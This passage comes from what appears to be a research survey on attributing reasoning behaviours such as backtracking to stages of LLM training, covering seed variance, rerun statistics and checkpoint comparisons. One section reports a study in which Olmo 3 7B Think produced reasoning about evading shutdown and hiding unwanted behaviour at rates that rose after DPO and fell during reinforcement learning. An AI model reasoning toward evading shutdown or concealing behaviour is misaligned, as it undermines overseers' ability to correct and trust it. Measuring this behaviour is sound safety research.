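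The effect of LoRA is harder to judge. The model from the small SFT run only partly reproduced Ai2's released model. On a test of whether a model acts like an assistant at all, it scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's model. Training on the full set may teach habits that the small run could only bring out of the base model. A cleaner comparison would test removing the data behind one behaviour, such as bold text, in both SFT and DPO, with full training and with LoRA. The amount of data removed is unlikely to explain the difference, since Xiao and Aranguri succeeded by removing a smaller share of theirs.

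Olmo 3 Think's SFT set consists of full thinking traces, many of which probably contain backtracking, so backtracking is more like a broad habit than a narrow one. Removing the top 10% of examples might not affect it, even if SFT had taught it. Researchers would probably need to remove backtracking from all the traces and from the midtraining data.

### Attribution for reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training text. If a model begins to check its work during RL-Zero, there may be no document to trace the behaviour to, and the cause would be some combination of the prompt, the rollouts and the rewards.

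The TracIn idea extends naturally to a single update. Let f measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability of backtracking after a planted error. Leaving out clipping and the correction for length, a rollout yᵢ to prompt x contributes roughly

ηₖ Aᵢ ∇f(θₖ) · ∇log π(yᵢ | x, θₖ)

where π is the probability the model gives the rollout and Aᵢ is its advantage, the reward minus the group's average. Two rollouts can both backtrack and have opposite effects. If one is correct and has an advantage of 0.75, it makes backtracking more likely, while a wrong one with −0.25 makes it less likely. A method that compares only the text would give both the same score.

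Removing a rollout also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. If a researcher deletes one of the correct rollouts, the average falls to 1/7, or about 0.14. The remaining correct rollout's advantage then rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and each incorrect rollout's advantage goes from −0.25 to −0.14.

A larger problem is that every update affects the later training data. Removing a prompt at step 100 slightly changes the model's weights, and so the rollouts it generates from step 101 onwards. The formula keeps the rollouts fixed, so its estimate can be fairly accurate for one update but may be far off for a whole run. DPO and SFT don't have this problem because their examples stay the same as the model changes.

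The existing tools leave this largely open. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested their method on reinforcement learning, and Goodfire wants to extend its predictions to RLVR and other stages. Meanwhile, researchers can compare the stage checkpoints to see whether a behaviour in the final model came from an earlier stage, which would avoid searching rollouts for something the model learned during SFT. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced unwanted behaviours in the final Tülu 3 model to patterns in its SFT data and found that reinforcement learning did not easily remove them.

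If the behaviour first appears during reinforcement learning, researchers need a record of every prompt, rollout, reward and set of token probabilities. Ai2's list of released material doesn't include the rollouts, so an outside group would have to rerun the training and save them. This is feasible for the mathematics RL-Zero model. At 256 rollouts per step, 2,000 steps produce 512,000 rollouts. With the original cap of 12,000 tokens each, they would total at most about 6 billion tokens, less than the 10.5 billion in Matlin and colleagues' sample.

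RL-Zero is also the best branch for this because it has no SFT or DPO stage, and Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the earlier training data. Each of its 13,314 mathematics problems would appear about five times on average in 2,000 steps, with new rollouts each time. Researchers could rank the problems by their total contribution to backtracking, repeat the run without the top tenth, and compare it with runs that leave out a random tenth. To isolate the effect of the rewards, they could keep the same problems but change the verifier, for example to give credit only when the working is also correct. Each version would need several random seeds, because small early differences change all later rollouts.

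## How much one published training run can prove

Two runs of the same recipe do not end at the same weights. The random seed determines the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, which tokens the model samples in its rollouts. Small early differences can then grow as training continues. Fixing the seed does not prevent this. When Chen and colleagues ran one DPO recipe twice with the same seed and batches, the runs agreed for five steps and then diverged.

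A public release usually contains one run per recipe. If a feature is stronger after reinforcement learning than before it, the cause may be the training method or the random seed. If it is the seed, a second run might not show the change.

One run is enough to show that a feature exists at a certain checkpoint, or that removing the feature changes what that checkpoint does. But "reinforcement learning strengthens backtracking" is a claim about a training recipe, so it predicts what would happen in other runs. The sample size for such a claim is the number of runs, and testing one model on thousands more problems does not increase it.

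### How much reruns differ

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained a model to operate a screen and repeated the same update with five seeds. The resulting models made one particular click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft of the paper had relied on a single run that never made the click. Yet all five runs were almost equally good at recognizing when a task was finished, so the effect of the seed depends on the behaviour being measured.

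A result from one run can have the wrong sign. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes, with three seeds each, on how much the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Rewarding accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and rewarding faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each of the six results was statistically significant because the usual test covers variation between test items, not between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured both kinds of variation for a fine-tuning recipe and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

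Other recipes vary less between runs. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds differed by 4.0 points on one benchmark and by at most 2.1 on the others. But two runs could agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language models, describes two tasks on which three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not.

The number of runs a researcher needs depends on the size of the gain (δ) and the standard deviation between seeds (σ). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is roughly

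runs of each recipe ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures that match this formula. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a researcher needs 16 runs of each recipe to confirm a 5-point gain and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain.

Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 7B Think's AIME 2025 score by 1.9 points and its IFBench score by 13.3. If scores from Ai2's recipe had a standard deviation of 5 points between training seeds, confirming the AIME gain would take about 109 runs with reinforcement learning and as many without it, while confirming the IFBench gain would take about three of each. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, five of each would be enough for AIME. Ai2 averages three evaluations per score, but this does not measure variation between seeds because all three test the same trained model.

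### A distance between two models' internals

To judge a change inside a model, researchers need a similar comparison for activations. Chen and colleagues built one by training Qwen3 1.7B on function calling, which means writing a correctly structured request to a program. They made four SFT runs of 29 steps on 900 examples, sets of DPO runs at 12, 29 and 60 steps, and several GRPO reinforcement-learning runs of 100 to 300 steps. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, while the GRPO runs updated all the weights.

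They ran each checkpoint on the same 500 passages of general text and recorded the activations at the last token in layers 14 and 22. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model turned these activations into feature strengths. The link between feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22 is the average product of their strengths:

wᵢⱼ = (1/500) Σₓ fᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x) are the two strengths on passage x, and the sum includes only the 2,000 largest products for each passage. A strong link means that the two features tend to be active on the same passages, not that one causes the other. The 10,000 strongest links form the co-activation graph, and the distance between two checkpoints is

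D = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in either graph)

If 183 of the 10,000 links in one graph are missing from the other, D is 366/10,183, or about 0.036.

The rerun band is the range of distances between runs that differ only in seed. A trained model falls outside the band if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
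|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT with LoRA, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT of all weights | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

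The first row has a fifth run because Chen and colleagues also scored an earlier one. SFT clearly changed the graph, but the distance between two SFT runs was more than half the distance from either one to the base. A list of the links that changed in a single run would therefore include many that would not change in a rerun.

The DPO results are at the edge of the band, and the number outside it does not rise steadily with more training. An earlier version of the paper reported counts of 0, 2 and 4, which looked like an effect that grew with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues withdrew that interpretation after discovering that they had built some graphs on different types of GPU. Rebuilding a graph from identical weights on another type shifted it by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as retraining the model did. Anyone who measures a long series of checkpoints should therefore use one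 type of GPU.

### What a result inside the band means

The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from one another, even though training raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. The graph did not separate the change behind this improvement from run-to-run variation.

That shows only that no change was detected, not that none occurred. Suppose every run replaces the same 90 links and 90 others of its own. Each run then differs from the base by 180 links. Two runs share the first 90 changes, but each has 90 of its own, so they also differ from each other by 180. Half of each run's change is common to all the runs, yet no run falls outside the band.

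The choice of text may also have hidden an effect, because Chen and colleagues trained on function calls and measured on general text. They repeated the measurement on function-calling prompts, but there it could not detect even SFT, so it could not be used to judge GRPO. The GRPO band is also wider than it would be if the runs differed only in seed, because they also differ in length and one used a modified reward.

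These results weaken earlier claims about reinforcement learning without refuting them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracks features through training and reports that SFT produces a fairly fixed set early, while reinforcement learning keeps replacing its most distinctive features. Chen and colleagues note that the study doesn't estimate how much its results would vary across reruns, so part of this turnover may be ordinary variation. They also cite a study in which the strongest of 146 statistically significant features ranked first in only one of five seeded runs. Claims about a single named feature are therefore especially risky.

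### An effect that was already in the base

Comparing a trained model with its base model can rule out some apparent effects of training without any reruns. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total link strength, almost the same as the base model's 42.7%. Both shares are far above the 33% average that Chen and colleagues got by shuffling the strengths among the base model's links, but that comparison tests whether the concentration is due to chance, not whether training caused it.

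A change outside the band also doesn't establish a new mechanism. Chen and colleagues tested this for SFT in a preregistered experiment on 4,816 held-out prompts. They corrupted the layer-14 features whose links appeared only in the SFT model's graph. This changed the model's output 12 times as much on average (3.5 times at the median) as corrupting random features that were active equally often, so the features do matter.

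If SFT had built a new mechanism from the features specific to the SFT graph, those features should also have mattered more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the features specific to the base graph. The result was the opposite with graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 links, and the test failed its own validity check with 2,000 links. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that SFT reliably changes which features are active together, not that it changes the computation.

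### Why four reruns give no better than 1 in 5

If SFT had no effect beyond the random variation between runs, the base model would look like one more run. The five checkpoints would be exchangeable in the statistical sense, meaning that nobody could tell from the distances which one was the base model.

A checkpoint is the odd one out if it is further from every other checkpoint than any of the others are from one another. Only one checkpoint can fit this description. If A and B both did, then A would be further than B from any third checkpoint C, and B would also be further than A from C, which is impossible.

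Exchangeable checkpoints all have the same chance of being the odd one out, and the chances add up to at most 1. With five checkpoints, the chance that it is the base is therefore at most 1/5. With k reruns, all of them outside the band,

p ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

A single run has no band, a pair of runs gives a bound of 1/3, and a researcher needs 19 reruns to reach the conventional 0.05. If only one chosen run has to be outside the band, the bound is weaker, at 1/k.

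The formula does not include the size of the effect. The first SFT run was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but this does not justify the tiny p-value it would normally imply, because the six distances in that average come from only four runs and so are not independent.

The 20% bound is the most we can prove from the ranking of the distances without further assumptions. It is not the probability that SFT did nothing. The size of the change and its replication in Llama are also evidence that SFT had an effect. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT reruns, and all 20 fell outside the band, which gives a bound of 1/21. Exchangeability is a simplification, since every run starts from the base model, which is not really a random draw.

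Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the chance of the two groups separating completely, in either direction, would be 1 in 35, because this happens in only two of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight runs to SFT and four to DPO. This shows that the two recipes differ, but not that SFT generally changes a model more than DPO, because the SFT runs used different data and a learning rate ten times as high.

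### The Tülu 3 checkpoints as a consistency check

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to the public 8B Tülu 3 models, which, unlike the models from their own runs, were trained at production scale. The distance was 0.331 from the base model to the SFT model and 0.204 from the SFT model to the DPO model. Two public reinforcement-learning models start from that DPO model. The one trained with PPO was 0.042 away from it, and the one trained with GRPO was 0.094 away. The two were 0.097 apart.

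Each reinforcement-learning model was at least as far from the other as from its starting point, as with Qwen. But one pair could give at best 1/3, and these two are not true reruns, because their algorithms and recipes differ. SFT and DPO have only one public model each. Chen and colleagues therefore call this a consistency check. They also decline to judge Tülu 3 by the bands from their small models. Their own results support that caution, because training all the weights instead of using LoRA, with the same data and number of steps, made the distances between SFT reruns about three times as large.

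### Why a longer run may behave differently

The full set of tests covers one 1.7B model, one narrow SFT dataset and a short reinforcement-learning run. Chen and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover long mathematical reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think had 2,300 steps of it, almost eight times as many as their longest run.

A consistent change could become easier to distinguish from the noise with more steps. If the part that all runs share grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the random part grows with the square root of that number, the shared part grows relative to the random part by a factor of √(2,300 / 300), or about 2.8, between steps 300 and 2,300. This is plausible because other studies found nearly straight paths in the weights. Rounding may increase the effect, since it hides small updates until they accumulate.

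The random part could also grow faster than that. Each model trains on its own rollouts, so a useful behaviour that appears early by chance will be reinforced more often. But in the one GRPO run that Chen and colleagues measured at several points, the distance from the base model did not grow between steps 100 and 300. Only repeated runs of a long training recipe could show which effect is larger.

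### What reruns and branches would cost

The most direct remedy is to restart reinforcement learning from Ai2's public DPO checkpoint with new seeds. The original 7B run took about 15 days and the later replication six. In a footnote, Ettinger and colleagues give slightly different times: 14 days on nine nodes for the original, and seven days on five nodes with the newer software. At eight GPUs per node, the seven-day run takes about 6,700 GPU-hours, which costs about $13,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 uses for its own estimates.

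| Purpose | Runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small rerun band | 4 | $54,000 |
| Two recipes compared, four runs each | 8 | $108,000 |
| A band that can reach p = 0.05 | 19 | $255,000 |

A similar programme for the 32B model would cost far more, since a single run of its final 21 days on 224 GPUs would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

The replication of the original 7B run is apparently not public. Ai2's release list includes only one 7B Think model and no checkpoints identified as coming from the replication. If the replication were available, the two runs would be a natural first pair to compare, but they would differ in software as well as chance, and two runs can reach similar benchmark scores with different internals.

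The seven RL-Zero models released by Ai2 offer the closest available estimate, without new training, of how much repeated runs vary. All seven start from the same 7B base model, but their tasks and settings differ, so they would probably be further apart than true reruns. If all seven were still further from the base than from one another, that would suggest a change common to reinforcement learning on this model, although the bound on the probability of this result arising by chance would be no better than 1/8.

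Branching tests the effect of one ingredient, such as the verifier or one group of examples, by starting two runs from the same checkpoint and changing only that ingredient. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, did this with OLMo 2 1B. Its midtraining run resumed from Ai2's last pretraining checkpoint, which included the optimizer state, and followed Ai2's published settings. The treated model and the control then went through identical post-training.

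For OLMo 2, the seed also fixes the order of the midtraining data, so both branches can train on the same text in the same order. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts soon diverge, so each branch needs several seeds. Olmo 3 is best branched at the start of a stage, where training normally begins with a new optimizer anyway, because Ai2's release list does not include optimizer states from partway through reinforcement learning.

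Ai2 applied the same reinforcement-learning recipe to the SFT and DPO models, and the run that started from the DPO model ended 2.2 points higher on average. It also trained the SFT model on two prompt sets, one filtered by the SFT model's success rate and one by the DPO model's, and got similar results. Ai2 reports no repeated seeds for either comparison, so we can't tell whether the 2.2-point difference is larger than the variation between reruns.

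Repeating a training run takes less compute with a smaller model. Chen and colleagues estimate that their original set of experiments took about 35 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what one 7B rerun would take, though this estimate may leave out the GRPO training. Small models are a good way to find out which measurements are stable and which vary widely before spending money on a large one, but they can't show how much results would vary across reruns of the larger model.

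### Checkpoint spacing and sudden emergence

Even with many seeds, the gaps between checkpoints limit claims of sudden emergence. If a model backtracks after 12% of mistakes at step 400 and after 88% at step 800, the change may have happened in one step or built up over all 400. To show that the change took fewer than 50 steps, a researcher needs checkpoints less than 50 steps apart around it.

Researchers can't recover the missing checkpoints from the published run, but they can save more often in a rerun. A 7B checkpoint takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving every 25 steps for 1,400 steps would take roughly 780 gigabytes. The change may come at a different step in the new run, so it is safer to save often throughout than only around the step where the first run changed.

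Comparisons between early checkpoints need particular care. In *Where and What to Reward?*, scores on one programming test ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 after one pass through the data, depending on the reward. By the fifth pass, code and mathematics scores were similar across rewards. The early gap mostly reflected how quickly each model had learned the answer format. Researchers who stopped after the first pass could have mistaken the gap for a difference in programming ability.

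Variation between seeds also limits claims about the order in which features and behaviors appear. Suppose a feature for detecting errors appears at step 500 and backtracking appears at step 600. If either can appear 200 steps earlier or later in a run with another seed, that order is weak evidence that the feature led to backtracking. To support that claim, the feature would need to appear before backtracking in each of several runs.

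Averaging several runs can make a sudden change look gradual. If backtracking jumps from 0 to 80% at step 300 in one run and at steps 400, 500 and 600 in three others, the average rises by 20 points at each of those steps. Researchers should therefore plot each run separately and compare the steps at which the change occurs.

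## What final weights leave out, and whether findings carry over to other models

Rerunning training takes more resources than any other way of getting evidence about a reasoning mechanism, and many questions can be answered without it. For example, when a model reaches a possible answer in its thinking trace, it can stop or write "Wait" and check the answer again. A researcher could ask five questions about what controls this choice, and answering them requires different parts of the training record.

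| Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Does the mechanism exist, and does it affect behaviour? | the final weights |
| Which stage installed it? | a checkpoint from the end of each stage |
| Did it appear before the reward rose? | closely spaced checkpoints from within reinforcement learning |
| Which data produced it? | the training data, and a way to retrain on an altered version |
| Would it have appeared anyway? | reruns with other seeds or an altered recipe |

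Anyone who can download a reasoning model can work on the first question, and some of the best mechanistic results answer only that one.

### What final weights can establish

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined the internals of three finished 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3 32B, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning an Alibaba base model on reasoning traces. They collected traces on five benchmarks and marked every sentence in which a model reached an answer it could have stopped at. Most rechecking did not change the answer. In 84 to 89% of traces, the model proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed a different one.

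After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average digit from the model's probabilities. They then compared activations at the end of this text:

v = (average activation when confidence is high) − (average activation when confidence is low)

If v represents confidence, adding it at the end of an answer proposal should make the model less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it should make the model more likely to. Both predictions held in all three models. The middle columns below give the change in the probability that the next token is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". The last column, measured without steering, gives the rank correlation between a proposal's position along v and whether the model stopped there.

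| Model | Adding v (points) | Subtracting v (points) | Correlation with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −22 | +36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | −22 | +42 | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 | +40 | 0.00 |

The direction v does more than change how likely a model is to write "wait". Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as much as v did, but it barely changed the models' reported confidence, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. The effect of v also lasts beyond one token. When they kept adding v after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace shrank by 1,323 tokens on average, and when they subtracted it, the trace grew by 2,511, with little effect on accuracy. When they added it from the first token, Olmo's traces became about 15% shorter, but its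 score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

This is good evidence that a confidence signal can control backtracking, and obtaining it required no training data or earlier checkpoints. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain whether the models normally use the signal this way. The zero in the table is the clearest reason for doubt. Steering along v makes the distilled model backtrack, but the model's natural position along v is unrelated to whether it stops.

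Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, because Olmo and Qwen3 both went through it and the distilled model did not. The three finished models also differ in their data and base models, so comparing them can't settle the question. Olmo's stage checkpoints could be used to test it. The explanation would be much more convincing if the correlation were near zero in the 32B SFT and DPO models and reached 0.49 only in the final one.

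*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found a simpler control in smaller distilled models, some built on Qwen and one on Llama. It reports that when a trace opens with "Okay" or "Alright", the model consistently backtracks and checks its work, writes much longer responses and does better at mathematics. DeepSeek trained these models on a mixture of direct solutions from its V3 model and backtracking ones from R1, so the opening word probably cues one kind of response or the other. Nobody outside DeepSeek can test this by checking how often "Okay" begins the R1 examples, because DeepSeek has not released the mixture.

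A study by Kang and co-workers, described in Hu and colleagues' survey, also has one finding that needs only finished models and another that needs control over the training data. The first is that reflection in a trace mostly confirms the answer the model already has, which agrees with the repeated proposals above. The second is that training on reflective traces makes the model's first attempt more accurate. Someone with only final weights might have concluded that reflective traces are useless.

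### What a base model adds

Researchers who have the base model as well as the final one can separate what post-training added from what was already there. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for the word "wait" across 120 models and checkpoints. Counting a word is a cruder measure than finding a direction in the activations, since a model can reconsider without writing "wait" or write it without reconsidering. But counting requires only sampled text, so a survey of this size is practical.

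| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, base | Final model | Training in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 0 | under 0.01 | reinforcement learning |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | under 0.01 | 3.25 | SFT |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 3.93 | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | about 5 | 4.5 | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |

The first two pairs are easy to interpret because the models in each pair differ by only one kind of training. Open-Reasoner-Zero's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, while "wait" appeared four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Part of this gain comes from a prompt template that suited the base model badly, but the pattern is general. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed rare in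 17 of the 18 models.

The Qwen3 pair shows that post-training introduced the word "wait", but not whether SFT or reinforcement learning did. Olmo's stage checkpoints show that the model wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, the stage in which Ai2 added thinking traces. The Olmo pair alone is misleading because it suggests that the model learned "wait" from ordinary pretraining text and that little changed afterwards.

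Sometimes no base model is available for comparison. Alibaba published base versions of several Qwen3 models but apparently not of the 32B, one of the three that Cheng and colleagues studied. The 14B base model hardly ever writes "wait", but a researcher could only guess that the 32B base behaved the same way, because models in one family don't always change alike. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, post-training made the 0.8B and 2B models write "wait" less often and the 4B and 9B models write it more often. The 14B base is an even worse substitute for studying internal mechanisms, because activations copied between two separately trained networks have no common meaning.

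Even when a base model is published, private training data can leave it unclear whether reinforcement learning created a habit or the base model already had it. The one exception among the 18 models, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, started from a base model that wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was more than 100 times as high, mostly in sentences where the model corrected itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, since Alibaba describes a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, but reinforcement learning may instead have created it almost from nothing. Searching the pretraining data for thinking traces would help decide between these explanations, but only Alibaba can do that.

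Researchers also need the training data to check for contamination, meaning test questions that the model saw in training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) included Olmo 3 alongside Qwen3 partly because Olmo's training data allows this check.

### What only the checkpoints show

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* measured how often Olmo 3 7B Think produced reasoning associated with seeking power or avoiding control, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The frequency of this reasoning didn't change steadily over training, although a before-and-after comparison assumes roughly steady change.

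| Checkpoint | Responses with such reasoning (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 16–36 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 28–49 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 | 34–58 |
| Step 450 | 35.5 | 25–46 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 13–32 |
| Final | 11.8 | 5–20 |

Comparing only the SFT and final models would show that further training roughly halved the behaviour, but it would miss an increase in between. The paper describes the behaviour as rising into early reinforcement learning and then falling. Its numbers fit a slightly different account, in which DPO caused most of the rise. The rate stayed between 34 and 41% at every measured step up to 450 except step 200, where it peaked. The two judging models agreed on only 55% of responses at that step, so the peak may be noise. The later fall is better supported, and finding when it happened required checkpoints from within the run.

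The same kind of series helps test whether more backtracking drove Olmo's improvement. Along the mathematics RL-Zero run, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" was about 1.6 times as common at step 400 as in the base model. It peaked at about three and a half times the base rate at step 1,900, then fell somewhat. Most of the rise in Ai2's AIME scores came in the first couple of hundred steps, so the model did not first learn to say "wait" far more often and then get better at mathematics. The mechanism behind the word could still have changed early, so it would be worth tracking a direction like Cheng and colleagues' v through the same checkpoints.

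The meaning of "wait" changed too. Kou and colleagues gave each checkpoint partial solutions, half of them with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| Checkpoint | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1 | 19.9 | 2.4 |
| RL-Zero, final | 73.7 | 25.4 | 2.9 |

By the end, the model caught many more errors but also interrupted correct work more often. A researcher who treats "wait" as a fixed sign of doubt would therefore misjudge either the earlier checkpoint or the final one. The share of occurrences written "Wait," with a capital and a comma also fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900, as the model began writing phrases like "Wait no". A feature that responds to the token "Wait" followed by a comma could seem to fade over those steps even though the model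 was reconsidering more than ever.

Checkpoints show that "wait" first appears during midtraining, but they can't separate the effect of the thinking traces from that of the other data in that stage. Kou and colleagues tested whether traces could be enough to introduce the word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use it, on 512 correct solutions whose sentences open with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with their own recipe, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear in about three million tokens.

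A small amount of data can therefore make a model use the word, and reinforcement learning can remove it again. In the first experiment, the word might have disappeared only because the algorithm penalized long responses, since nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, and the word still disappeared. They intervened on the data directly, which most studies of reasoning models do not do, but showing what can happen in a small Qwen model does not establish what happened in Olmo.

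The hardest of the five questions is whether Olmo would have learned to backtrack anyway, because answering it requires reruns like those of Chen and colleagues. Ai2 reports that Google has recreated the Olmo 3 7B pretraining run with different software on its own TPU chips. If Google published the checkpoints, researchers could compare two full-sized base models made from one recipe. But they would still have no repeat of midtraining or reinforcement learning, the stages that most of the questions about backtracking concern.

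### Where researchers could repeat a finding

To confirm a finding about training from Olmo, researchers need another training pipeline with a comparable record. The table covers nine candidates. Its entries for Marin (an open project that began at Stanford), Apertus (from a group of Swiss universities) and SmolLM3 (from Hugging Face) describe their 2025 releases.

| Pipeline | Training data before RL | RL tasks and verifiers | Public checkpoints |
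|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | public | public | each stage, and within RL for the 7B |
| Tülu 3, 8B to 405B | Meta's private, Ai2's public | public | each post-training stage; within RL unclear |
| K2-V2, 70B, and K2 Think V2 | public | described as open | base training; within RL unclear |
| K2 Horizon, 0.9B to 375B | public for the 7B, promised for the 375B | unclear | base and midtraining for the 7B; none identified within RL |
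| Marin, 8B and 32B | public | no RL stage | within pretraining |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | public | no RL with verifiable rewards | within pretraining |
| SmolLM3, 3B | public | no RL stage | within pretraining and after later stages |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | private (Qwen2.5) | public | final models; within RL unclear |
| Olmicro, 275M to 2.7B | public | no RL stage | 1,707 within base training |

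Only Olmo 3 clearly offers checkpoints from within reinforcement learning together with all the earlier data. To test a claim about what happens at step 400 of reinforcement learning on a second fully open family, researchers would therefore have to train one. Claims about midtraining are easier to test because SmolLM3 also has relevant checkpoints. Kou and colleagues found that SmolLM3's base model writes "wait" 4.2 times per 1,000 tokens, close to Olmo's rate, and attributed this to the reasoning data in its training mix. The checkpoints could show whether the word appears as abruptly in SmolLM3 as it did in Olmo.

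K2 Horizon could become the most valuable addition, but it was called "fully open" before all of its materials were released. MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university whose Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) built the six models, announced on 3 September that each came with weights, code, training data and methodology. But IFM's model page *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* stated in early September that only the final checkpoint was out and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's page *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* describes a model from the first of two stages of its final training, with the finished version still to come.

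The 7B model's release is further along. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, its data, recipe, training code and intermediate checkpoints are public. The page lists revision tags for the end of base training and for midtraining stages, but none for SFT or reinforcement learning. A researcher could look for the stage at which backtracking appears in this model, but for now could not trace it through reinforcement learning.

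K2 Think V2 is a reasoning model built on K2-V2, an earlier model from the same institute's LLM360 project. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* calls it open from pretraining data through to evaluation, but the article is press text and doesn't mention checkpoints from partway through reinforcement learning.

Olmicro has no reasoning model, but testing whether something would have happened anyway takes the least compute with its models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five base models with a shared recipe and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Nineteen reruns, the number that Chen and colleagues' bound requires for p = 0.05, would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. One reinforcement-learning run of Olmo 3 7B Think takes about 6,700, though on older GPUs. Ai2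 reports that further training substantially improves the mathematical reasoning of even the smallest models, so outside groups could add their own reinforcement-learning stage and repeat it many times.

Differences in both size and architecture make it harder to carry such results back to Olmo 3. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. Findings about particular attention heads may have no counterpart in those layers. Ai2 could predict the 2.7B model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points from the four smaller models, but the models may still use different mechanisms to reach their scores.

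### Mechanisms that recur, and some that don't

Most cross-family tests so far use finished models. One of the more successful tests was of the confidence direction, whose steering effect held in all three models and whose link to ordinary stopping held in two.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar partial success. It used a form of activation patching to trace how a Qwen model evaluates a source. In early layers, the tokens that present the source mattered most, and in later layers, the position where the model writes its answer did. The same sequence appeared in Olmo 3.1 32B Think, but earlier in the network. A related effect had the same sign in both models, with a ratio of 3.4 in Olmo and 7.7 in Qwen. The paper attributes the difference partly to its method, which skips the thinking trace. Qwen supports skipping the trace as a normal mode and Olmo does not, so the test put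 Olmo in an unfamiliar situation.

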